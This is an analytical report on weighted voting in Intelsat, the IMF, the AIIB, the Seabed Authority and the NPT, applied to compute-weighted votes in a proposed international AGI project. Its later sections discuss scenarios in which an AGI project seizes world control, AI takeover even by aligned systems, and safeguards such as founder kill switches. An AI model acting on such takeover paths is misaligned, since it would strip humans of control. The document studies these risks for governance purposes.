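The treaty, FCDO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the opening American quota as 61.0 per cent, and its 19 quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. Later members could have at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore never fall below 50.6 per cent, so the United States kept its majority. Forethought gives an opening share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because a share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, just short of a majority.

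The committee was supposed to seek unanimity first, but a simple majority of votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. If 60 days passed without agreement, the margin for some of these matters fell to 8.5, which equaled the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan.

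The table gives each group's Banzhaf power at the start, assuming that the Europeans voted as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan voted as another.

| Decision | Votes needed | United States (61 votes) | Europe (30.5) | Canada, Australia and Japan (8.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Over 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Important | 73.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some important ones, after 60 days | 69.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

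The other members' 39 votes gave them no power over ordinary decisions once a meeting took place, but they could prevent a meeting by staying away, because the quorum was also 69.5 votes. On important decisions, the Europeans had as much power as the United States with half as many votes. For some of these decisions, that lasted only 60 days, after which the Americans could turn to their other three allies for votes.

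The arrival of new members weakened Europe further. Once they held more than about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could reach the 12.5-point margin without any of the founding European members, if everyone else supported it. The American and European shares shrank at the same rate, but of the two, only the United States kept enough votes to block a decision.

In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules could still matter, because a member that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

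### How the American majority ended

The 1964 agreement was temporary. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. The agreement called for permanent arrangements by 1 January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973. The old rules stayed in force until then, which gave the United States a reason to negotiate slowly.

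The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the satellites. The American company Comsat, which had managed the system, handed that job to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Important decisions on the new board needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, so 40 per cent would normally be enough to block them. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to block a decision.

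The members also had to decide how to update their votes. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) describes a proposal to measure how much each member used the satellites and compare that with its quota. A member with a quota of 3 per cent and 4 per cent of the use would buy another 1 per cent of Intelsat, so it would have to pay for its extra votes. A rule that gave votes for compute would lack this restraint, because a developer would get votes for chips it kept for its own use.

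This record is fairly encouraging. The strongest member gave up its majority and stayed, and 83 countries eventually joined the temporary arrangement, according to UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II*. The other members also had few alternatives. From 1965, American policy banned the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

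Those alternatives appeared one by one. The Soviet Union's system, Intersputnik, stayed small, but Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972 and Europe's regional system, Eutelsat, launched its first in 1983. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor ones too. The United States also lost its main political reason for supporting the system when the Cold War ended. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

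Intelsat lost its position because its members could get the same service elsewhere. Unfair votes probably had little to do with it, since members had already reformed the voting rules in 1973. A compute-weighted AI body might hold together for as long as American chips have no good substitute, much as Intelsat did while American rockets had none. But satellites were worth sharing, since one system could serve everyone and a country that left had to pay for another. A developer that left an AI body would still have its own data centres.

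### How the IMF turns economic size into votes

The IMF gives each member a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. The American quota is about $112 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four figures guide the size of a country's quota, each measured as a share of the world total: GDP (weighted at 50 per cent), openness (30 per cent), variability (15 per cent) and official reserves (5 per cent).

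Openness is the value of payments into and out of the country, and variability is how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. GDP is itself a mixture. The IMF takes 60 per cent of it at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. A country with 20 per cent of world GDP and 10 per cent of everything else would score

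0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 15 per cent.

The IMF then raises each score to the power of 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100. This slightly favours small countries, because a country that starts with 100 times another's score ends up with only about 79 times as much.

The formula guides the quotas, but members bargain over the final figures. A country's quota doesn't fall automatically when its economy shrinks.

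Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. Each used to get 250, on top of one vote for every 100,000 SDR (the IMF's unit of account) of its quota (vLex's *What are quotas?*). Basic votes mattered less each time quotas rose, so a 2008 reform fixed them as a constant share of all votes, now about 5 per cent, or about 0.03 per cent for each of the 191 members. They make a real difference to a tiny state but hardly change who can win a vote. The United States has 17.4 per cent of quotas and, with basic votes included, about 16.5 per cent of votes.

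Loans and most other decisions need a simple majority, while major ones need 70 or 85 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States is the only country with more than 15 per cent of the votes, so it is the only one that can block the most important decisions, those needing 85 per cent, by itself. It can't pass them alone, since it would need the support of members with another 68.5 per cent. Changing quotas also needs 85 per cent, so the other members can't remove the American veto without American consent.

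### How far the votes have fallen behind

IMF voting shares still follow a deal that members reached in 2010, which took effect in January 2016. China has about 6 per cent of the votes, slightly less than Japan.

| Measure | United States (%) | China (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMF votes | 16.5 | about 6 |
| World GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| World GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | about 26 | about 17 |
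| The IMF's 60/40 mixture of the two | about 22 | about 18 |

The purchasing-power figures come from *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the partisan Bulgarian site Pogled.info. It argues that the United States would lose its veto if votes followed real economic weight. That is true only at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, or under the IMF's own blend of the two, the American share of world GDP is well above 15 per cent. The case for giving China more votes is much stronger, because it has only about a third of the votes that any of these measures would give it. The choice of measure would also matter for compute, since votes based on inference capacity would favour different companies from votes based on training capacity.

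The latest quota review did nothing about this. In the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), members approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota, which leaves each member's share the same. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that Brazil wants votes redistributed, but that countries with more power don't want to give any up.

Even this increase has been stuck for years. It takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas have consented in writing, according to the IMF (2025). Members other than the United States have only about 82.6 per cent. Lawder and Shalal reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the increase, although the current and previous Treasury secretaries supported it. Some Republicans thought it favoured China, because members had also agreed to revise the shares later. In May, the IMF's board gave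 members another six months to consent, until 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In late November, the IMF was still using the quotas from the earlier deal.

Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the next review, in 2028, as the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They expect members to see the result as illegitimate unless both the formula and the shares change, particularly for China and India. But under the principles the IMF (2026) has adopted for future reforms, members should avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. This limit makes a deal easier to accept for countries that would lose votes, but a country as far behind as China would probably need several reviews to catch up, and these can be five years apart.

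The IMF has therefore been stable in the sense that its members have stayed and the strongest one still pays. Members' shares of the vote have also been stable, which is what the complaints are about.

### Did unfair votes create a rival bank?

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, when Congress had not yet approved the 2010 deal on IMF votes. The bank opened in January 2016, ten days before the deal took effect. Asian central bankers had complained that their countries' votes didn't match the size of their economies, according to GlobalCapital's *Asian countries call for more room at the IMF table*. Many people conclude that China built its own institution because it couldn't get enough votes in the existing ones.

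The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The AIIB lends for projects such as railways and power stations, so its closest rivals are the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. The IMF lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, so frustration over IMF votes can only be part of the reason for the new bank. China also had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, and Asia needed infrastructure. China might well have wanted its own bank even with a fair share of IMF votes. When the IMF reform finally took effect, China kept the AIIB and stayed in the IMF.

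Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) with about 3 per cent of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1 per cent. Neither lacked votes at the IMF, so they must have had other reasons for joining. Like the IMF, the AIIB weights votes by members' contributions. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China can block them, as the United States can at the IMF. China seems to have objected to its own share of IMF votes rather than to weighted voting.

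A strong member with too few votes can therefore stay in the old body and build a second one beside it. For AI safety, this could be worse than if the member left openly, because a developer could choose the more lenient body if each had its own testing rules.

### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, includes most countries but not the United States. According to Forethought's overview, the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it. If that were its only reason, the refusal would be strong evidence that powerful states stay out of bodies with equal votes.

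The Authority gives its members equal votes but protects states with large interests through its Council. The Council has separate chambers for the biggest consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, the main exporters, and a larger set of mostly developing countries. An important decision needs two-thirds of the whole Council, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Three of the four large consumers can therefore stop a decision that everyone else supports. Members must agree unanimously on how to share the profits.

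The history supports only part of Forethought's claim. President Reagan refused to sign the original treaty in 1982, partly because he thought the United States would have too little influence over decisions. He also objected to the forced transfer of mining technology and to amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. A new agreement in 1994 removed or weakened most of these terms and created the present chambers. It also reserved a Council seat for the country that then had the largest economy, if it joined.

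The United States signed that agreement and took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998, so weighted voting was probably not an absolute condition. The Senate has never approved the treaty. Approval takes a two-thirds majority, and in 2012 enough senators to block it declared their opposition. They objected mainly to a loss of sovereignty and to paying royalties to an international body. The voting terms helped keep the United States out in 1982, but they are a poor explanation for its absence since 1994.

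Separate chambers could carry over to AI better than weighted votes. The largest developers could have a chamber that can block decisions but not pass them, and countries with almost no compute could have another. But the Authority's experience also shows that a strong state outside such a body can try to bypass it. In April 2025, President Trump told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas that the Authority regulates.

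### What research says about weighted votes

Forethought's overview, a self-described rough note based on about 20 hours' work, summarises much of the academic literature. Of 266 international organisations, about 45 per cent decide by majority with equal votes, 35 per cent by unanimity and 20 per cent by weighted votes. Weighted votes are common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity such as coffee or tin. Security organisations are more likely to require unanimity, so compute-weighted votes may be less likely if governments come to see AI mainly as a military matter.

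The usual explanation, which the overview takes from the law professors Posner and Sykes, is a trade-off between speed and the risk to members of being outvoted. A lower voting threshold lets a body decide faster but makes a member more likely to lose a vote on something it cares about. Weighted votes reduce that risk for strong states, which makes them more willing to join, and increase it for weak ones.

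The overview also lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. Outvoted members are less likely to feel bound by the result, and the weakest members are the easiest to outvote. This is a plausible prediction from theory, but nobody seems to have compared compliance in similar bodies with and without weighted voting. The weakness may also matter less for AI than for other subjects, because the parties that must comply with a rule on training large models would hold most of the votes, whereas equal voting would put their compliance in doubt.

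The best evidence in favour of weighted voting comes from a 1980 article by the lawyer Stephen Zamora. He found that organisations with weighted votes were the most efficient and reached consensus most often, but he attributed this to their narrow tasks, objective criteria and capable staff. Such organisations may adopt weighted votes because their members already agree on most things, in which case the voting rule explains little of their success. Commodity organisations could also take their weights from import and export figures, which are much more reliable than any current estimate of who owns AI chips.

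Equal votes don't necessarily restrain powerful members, either. When some members of the GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the largest traders withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization. The others had to accept its terms or lose their access to the biggest markets. Their equal votes in the GATT didn't protect them, because the largest traders could leave together.

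### How often compute votes would need updating

National shares of the world economy change slowly, so an IMF vote that is a few years old is still roughly right. Shares of compute change much faster. In 2025, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while the world's stock roughly tripled, which increased OpenAI's share by about a third. If a developer's share kept growing at that rate, its votes would be about 9 per cent too low four months after they were set and 25 per cent too low after a year. With a review every five years, as at the IMF, a developer that started with 10 per cent of the votes would have about 42 per cent of the compute by the first review.

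The data would support updates about once a year at most. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute could be wrong by more than a quarter in either direction, so quarterly updates would mostly reflect errors unless companies let inspectors examine their records. The body could also average each holder's compute over three years, as the IMF does with GDP, so that buying chips just before the count would gain fewer votes. The loss of accuracy can be small even when compute grows quickly. If a developer's stock grows from 10 to 40 to 160 units over three annual counts while the world's grows from 100 to 300 to 900, its current share is 17.8 per cent and its share of the three-year total is 16.2 per cent.

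The updates would have to be automatic. If each one needed an 85 per cent vote, the members about to lose power could block it, as they can at the IMF.

States' shares of compute change more slowly than companies', but even a small change can matter if it lifts a state's share past the pass mark. The United States has about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022. If that total tripled in a year and 78 per cent of the new chips went to the United States, as in the first half of 2026, its share would rise to 76 per cent. In a body that weighted votes by where compute is located and had a pass mark of 75 per cent, the United States could then pass any decision by itself. A cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent would prevent this, but the United States would have to agree to it while it still needed the other members' votes.

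## A proposed international AGI project with votes by equity

Intelsat is also the model for a proposed international project to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the proposal a tentative best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong. No state has tried it, so readers can learn from the draft what its voting rules would allow, but not how governments would behave under them.

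### Who would own the project

The project would have nine founding states. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity.

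| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 | States only |

A country in good standing is a non-member that has not attacked the members or trained very large models without the project's permission. These countries would split half of their 10 per cent equally and half by population. Companies could buy equity and receive profits, but not vote. The draft treaty sets its own size threshold by inviting companies worth more than $1 trillion to join as members.

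Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The FLOP threshold is ten times the one in the American state laws, and the project could change it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

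Votes are allocated by equity, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract, what values the AI must follow, when to release a model, who is in good standing and whether to change the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States would run the project from day to day, which makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to deadlock.

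### Counting the votes

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision. Its Banzhaf power over ordinary decisions would therefore be 100 per cent.

Whether the founders can pass a major decision by themselves depends on which equity counts. If all of it does, the nine founders have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight founders other than the United States shared their 15 per cent equally, each would have just under 1.9 per cent, so any one of them, even New Zealand, could keep the founders below two-thirds by voting against. The United States could still get the missing votes from other states if they had bought some of the 23 per cent.

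Companies might instead buy the whole 23 per cent. If their non-voting equity were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. If countries in good standing had no votes either, its share would rise to 77.6 per cent.

| Equity that votes | United States (%) | Other founders (%) | Everyone else (%) |
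| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 52 | 15 | 33 |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 67.5 | 19.5 | 13 |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0 |
| All except the 10 per cent for countries in good standing | 57.8 | 16.7 | 25.6 |

The treaty text suggests that companies' equity is left out when vote shares are calculated. It makes "vote share" proportional to equity and gives companies no votes, and a share of the votes would normally mean a share of those that can be cast. But the summary of the proposal gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which is correct only if all equity counts, including companies'. The text also suggests that countries in good standing would have no vote, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. A final treaty would have to settle both points.

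The United States might have its two-thirds majority from the start, because the project would sell the 23 per cent of equity in stages, and nobody could vote with that equity before the first sale. To end that majority, other states would need to buy just over 1 per cent of the project's total equity if countries in good standing could vote, and just over 11 per cent if they couldn't.

The founders' condition would then be the only limit on American power. Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. If the United States already had two-thirds of the votes, its Banzhaf power over major decisions would be about 25 per cent, and the other founders would share the remaining 75 per cent. That is a large share for countries with less than a quarter of the votes, although the index does not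 measure the pressure Washington can put on its allies.

This condition is in the proposal but not in the draft treaty. Under the draft, if companies' equity is not counted, the United States could choose the AI's values, decide which countries were in good standing and rewrite the treaty without any ally's support. The omission looks like an oversight, since MacAskill says he wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. But it would deprive the other founders of most of what they had bargained for.

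The rule for board seats could cause a similar problem. MacAskill would give seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would have about 0.2 per cent and the Netherlands about 0.9. The Netherlands would then have no seat, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

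### Could the project become a world government?

The voting rules would matter far more if the project ended up running the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that the project can make its AGI do what the project wants. The AGI would then have to obey someone, most obviously the project's board, which would also settle anything the AGI's written principles left unclear. The next step in the argument is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The board would then control systems far more capable than anything its rivals had. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would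 hand power back only if it chose to.

How likely an AGI project is to become a world government depends on who builds AGI and on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far it can go without outside help. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A single state's project is harder to restrain, but other countries could threaten to withhold the parts it needs to make chips. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that a coalition is even harder to restrain from outside, because it could include the whole supply chain. Under the plan, supplier countries would therefore restrain the United States partly through their votes inside the project instead of through their control of supplies. That makes the missing founders' condition even more important.

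One commenter on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong forum version of the note, rejects its starting point. The commenter thinks that AGI leads to an AI takeover whether or not it is aligned, since even obedient systems would soon turn their masters into something no longer human. The note's partial answer, in a footnote, is that project designs probably differ less in their risk of misaligned AI than in their risk of autocracy. If the commenter is right, the objection applies to any AGI project, so it gives no reason to prefer one way of allocating votes over another.

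### Why fix the votes?

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed number of votes, because populations could grow extremely fast after AGI. Countries might use artificial wombs and robot carers to produce and raise children, or treat digital minds as citizens. If votes were proportional to population, the country that grew fastest could take control. MacAskill and Hadshar also reject one vote per country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept it.

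The argument for fixed votes is even stronger for compute, which already grows much faster than any population. Suppose two states have 60 and 40 units of compute and votes in proportion. The first state's compute grows by half each year, while the second's doubles. After two years they have 135 and 160 units, so the second state has 54 per cent of the votes and can pass anything that needs only a simple majority. If AI systems could build chip factories, the state that put the most of its economy into chips and the least into its people might end up with the most votes.

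If votes were allocated by population and digital citizens counted, votes could also come to depend on compute. Digital citizens need chips to run on, so a state could gain voters just by buying more chips.

With fixed equity, a state that doubled its compute would gain no votes. It might still want the chips for military or commercial reasons, but it wouldn't have the added incentive to race for votes. The initial American share of 52 per cent is also well below the United States' current share of compute.

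MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed voting weights could eventually become "very disproportionate". A founding country with 2 per cent of the votes might one day have 20 per cent of the world's people or compute, and would then have much the same complaint as China has at the IMF. They propose making the first arrangement temporary and renegotiating it later, when people have thought more about the problem and have AGI to help them.

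### Renegotiating after AGI

The draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. If it is unclear whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides. This matters because Forethought's definition is demanding, requiring AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

A deadline for renegotiating the project's governance that falls after AGI is probably too late for the weaker founders. Unlike the American lead in satellites, which the Europeans expected to shrink, a lead in AGI could grow before the next negotiation. In the fast scenario that most worries MacAskill and Hadshar, the project might already be governing the world by the time its members met to decide how to run it.

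The draft also doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old rules stayed in force, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every offer. If the treaty lapsed, the other founders would lose their votes, while half the project's data centres would still be in the United States. The other founders would have more bargaining power if the deadline fell before AGI, perhaps when AI reached some lower level of ability that outside testers could check.

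Another plan in the same series has an earlier deadline. When AI crossed agreed thresholds of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Negotiators would at least meet before the most dangerous stage, but a month is very short compared with the years Intelsat's members needed.

### One project or several?

The plan is meant to create a monopoly. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for training the most powerful models would be close to 10,000, compared with about 2,200 for the five large American developers. MacAskill thinks a monopoly would let the developer pause for months at a dangerous moment, postpone the most harmful uses of AI and protect the trained models from theft. With several governments in charge, no single country would control superintelligence.

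Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, also tentatively. It argues that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they compete to sell good AI services to the public. A single project could publish its risk analyses and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But officials could end these arrangements, whereas companies facing real competition have to keep selling. The note asks what would stop the project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". MacAskill's voting rules don't answer this question, because votes restrain a government only if it still accepts the result.

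The 2024 note also argues that one project probably would not reduce racing much. Western companies would no longer race each other, but teams inside the project might, and regulation could reduce racing between companies even without the project. Combining the West's compute could widen the American lead over China and give the project more time to pause. But China might respond by combining its own developers or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

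MacAskill also compares his project with alternatives, including one run by the American government alone, against which the case for partners is strong. A model in a footnote to the world government note gives any democratic leader a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2^*n*, which is 0.16 per cent for four. On this model, the founders' condition lowers the risk to less than 1 in 10,000, because six leaders would have to agree. But for ordinary decisions *n* is one, so the risk stays at 20 per cent.

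These numbers are too optimistic, because the model treats leaders as independent. Voters in several democracies may turn to strongmen in the same decade, and a small ally that depends on American troops may go along with an American president it distrusts. The model is more useful for showing how much protection against a takeover depends on which decisions count as ordinary. Someone who wanted to seize the project might not need to win a vote on a major decision if a simple majority could appoint its managers or change its security rules.

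The comparison with regulated private companies is closer, and MacAskill has moved some way towards that option. He writes in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting the note. He now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment. If he is right about both, there is much less reason to accept a monopoly.

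### Would the United States join, and would it stay?

The plan offers the United States money, talent and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing got their equity free and investors bought all the rest, the United States would pay 52/90 of the bill, or about $578 billion. That is $422 billion less than it would pay alone, and it would still control every ordinary decision. The eight smaller founders would pay $167 billion between them. Split equally, that would be about $21 billion each, or roughly 8 per cent of New Zealand's annual output, so they would more likely divide the bill by size.

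American companies might not see this as much of a saving, because they already pay for their own training runs. They could invest in the project, but their equity would bring no votes. To get its 52 per cent of the votes, the US government would have to pay for the equity itself and ask Congress for the money. Congress has taken years over a much less controversial increase in IMF quotas.

Other countries could also pressure the United States to join by withholding chipmaking equipment, selling it to China, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. At the extreme, they could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today. He thinks they would become more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, since a country that feared losing all its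 power would take much bigger risks. The threats might work even if they weren't very believable, because the plan would require so little of the United States.

The incentive to stay is weaker. Once the project had AGI, AI systems could replace many of the foreign researchers, and the United States would already have half of the data centres. Chips would be the partners' best remaining source of pressure. If the American stock would otherwise triple in a year, a complete cut-off would leave the United States with only a third of the chips it expected to have. That would do serious harm unless AGI had already helped it build its own supply chain. Forethought also proposes giving the founders kill switches for the data centres and dividing the encrypted models among them, so that the United States would lose more than its partners' goodwill by leaving.

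### What excluded states might do

China could join the project only by buying equity. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent and countries in good standing had no votes, it would have 25.6 per cent of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision. It would have to stop its own frontier training, invest hundreds of billions of dollars at the prices above, and accept that the founders could outvote it on everything. Its models are only months behind the American ones, so it might well prefer to keep developing its own.

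Poorer countries would get more from staying in good standing, although their share of the profits would be modest at first. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified. A country of 10 million people would receive about $320 million, or $32 per person, and India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person. Cheap access to AI and the freedom to trade AI products would probably be worth more than these payments. Countries that lost their good standing would lose the ability to take part in that trade.

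The project would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. This would be hard to enforce against a body that had superintelligence and also decided who was in good standing. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that frightened outsiders might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. They think large benefits and credible reassurances could prevent this. The benefits are fairly easy to design, but a credible reassurance would probably have to rest on something outsiders controlled, and the draft gives them no such control.

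Insiders could also steal the technology. A reader of Forethought's report on Intelsat objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a project shared among several countries to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could be reason enough to reject it. MacAskill's proposal lists the same danger among its drawbacks. A single project has fewer security systems to defend than several companies do, but it is a more valuable target, and spies could infiltrate any of nine governments.

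A rival draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives China, which the AGI project excludes, a much stronger position. Its executive council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to any new policy. If they disagree, the existing rules stay in force. This suits a treaty meant to stop something, because a deadlock leaves the ban in place, but it would work badly for a project that has to keep choosing what to build. Every other country, including the Netherlands and Japan, would have no vote on the council unless the United States and China later admitted it.

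## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and similar plans for AI

The founders of MacAskill's AGI project would pay for their privileges, whereas the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gives five states a special status because they had the bomb first. Some researchers want a similar agreement for the chips that train AI, and the United States already decides which countries may buy many of them. The treaty is good evidence of how outsiders react to a fixed privilege, but weaker evidence of whether a ban on chips would work, because people can copy an AI model but not a warhead.

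### What the 1967 date decides

Under Article IX of the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, 18 months before the treaty opened for signature. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Because the rule depends only on passing a threshold by a set date, China, with a handful of tests, got the same status as the United States, with tens of thousands of warheads.

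The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons but bars them from handing them over or helping anyone else build them. Only the other parties must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Each of the five can veto any amendment, as can any other party that is on the IAEA's board when the amendment is circulated.

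In return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear states kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and were promised help with it. They also got Article VI, which requires every party to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check whether the non-nuclear states are keeping their promise, but nobody can enforce Article VI, which sets no deadline, number of warheads or penalty.

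### How the treaty has fared

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

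India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. It has always called the treaty discriminatory, and it could join with that status only if all five existing nuclear-weapon states agreed to an amendment. But in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on selling civilian nuclear technology to countries without full inspections. India got much of what the treaty offers its members while keeping its bombs, which suggests that countries will make exceptions to a fixed legal status when an outsider becomes important enough.

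The five nuclear-weapon states have partly kept their promise to disarm. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, so the usable arsenal is growing again.

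In 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to press the five nuclear states for more. The treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely, and the parties extended it indefinitely. With fixed periods, the non-nuclear states could have threatened to let the treaty lapse each time the five failed to disarm.

Conferences to review the treaty are still held about every five years, but the one that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further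 away* (2026).

The disputes over disarmament are more relevant to AI. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, while quarrelling about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one of the deleted passages had said that extending the treaty forever did not mean the five could keep their weapons forever. If a treaty gave the largest AI developers a special status, they might also work together to protect it, even though they are rivals.

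None of this has yet broken up the treaty, which has 191 parties. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept their status for more than half a century, despite the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining the treaty. The number of members without nuclear weapons is therefore a poor measure of how many countries the treaty stopped. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

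In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarised these studies and added a more careful one, which compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. This is fairly strong evidence that the treaty helped, but the comparison can only account for motives that researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb will hide it if it can, so nobody can be sure that the matched countries were alike.

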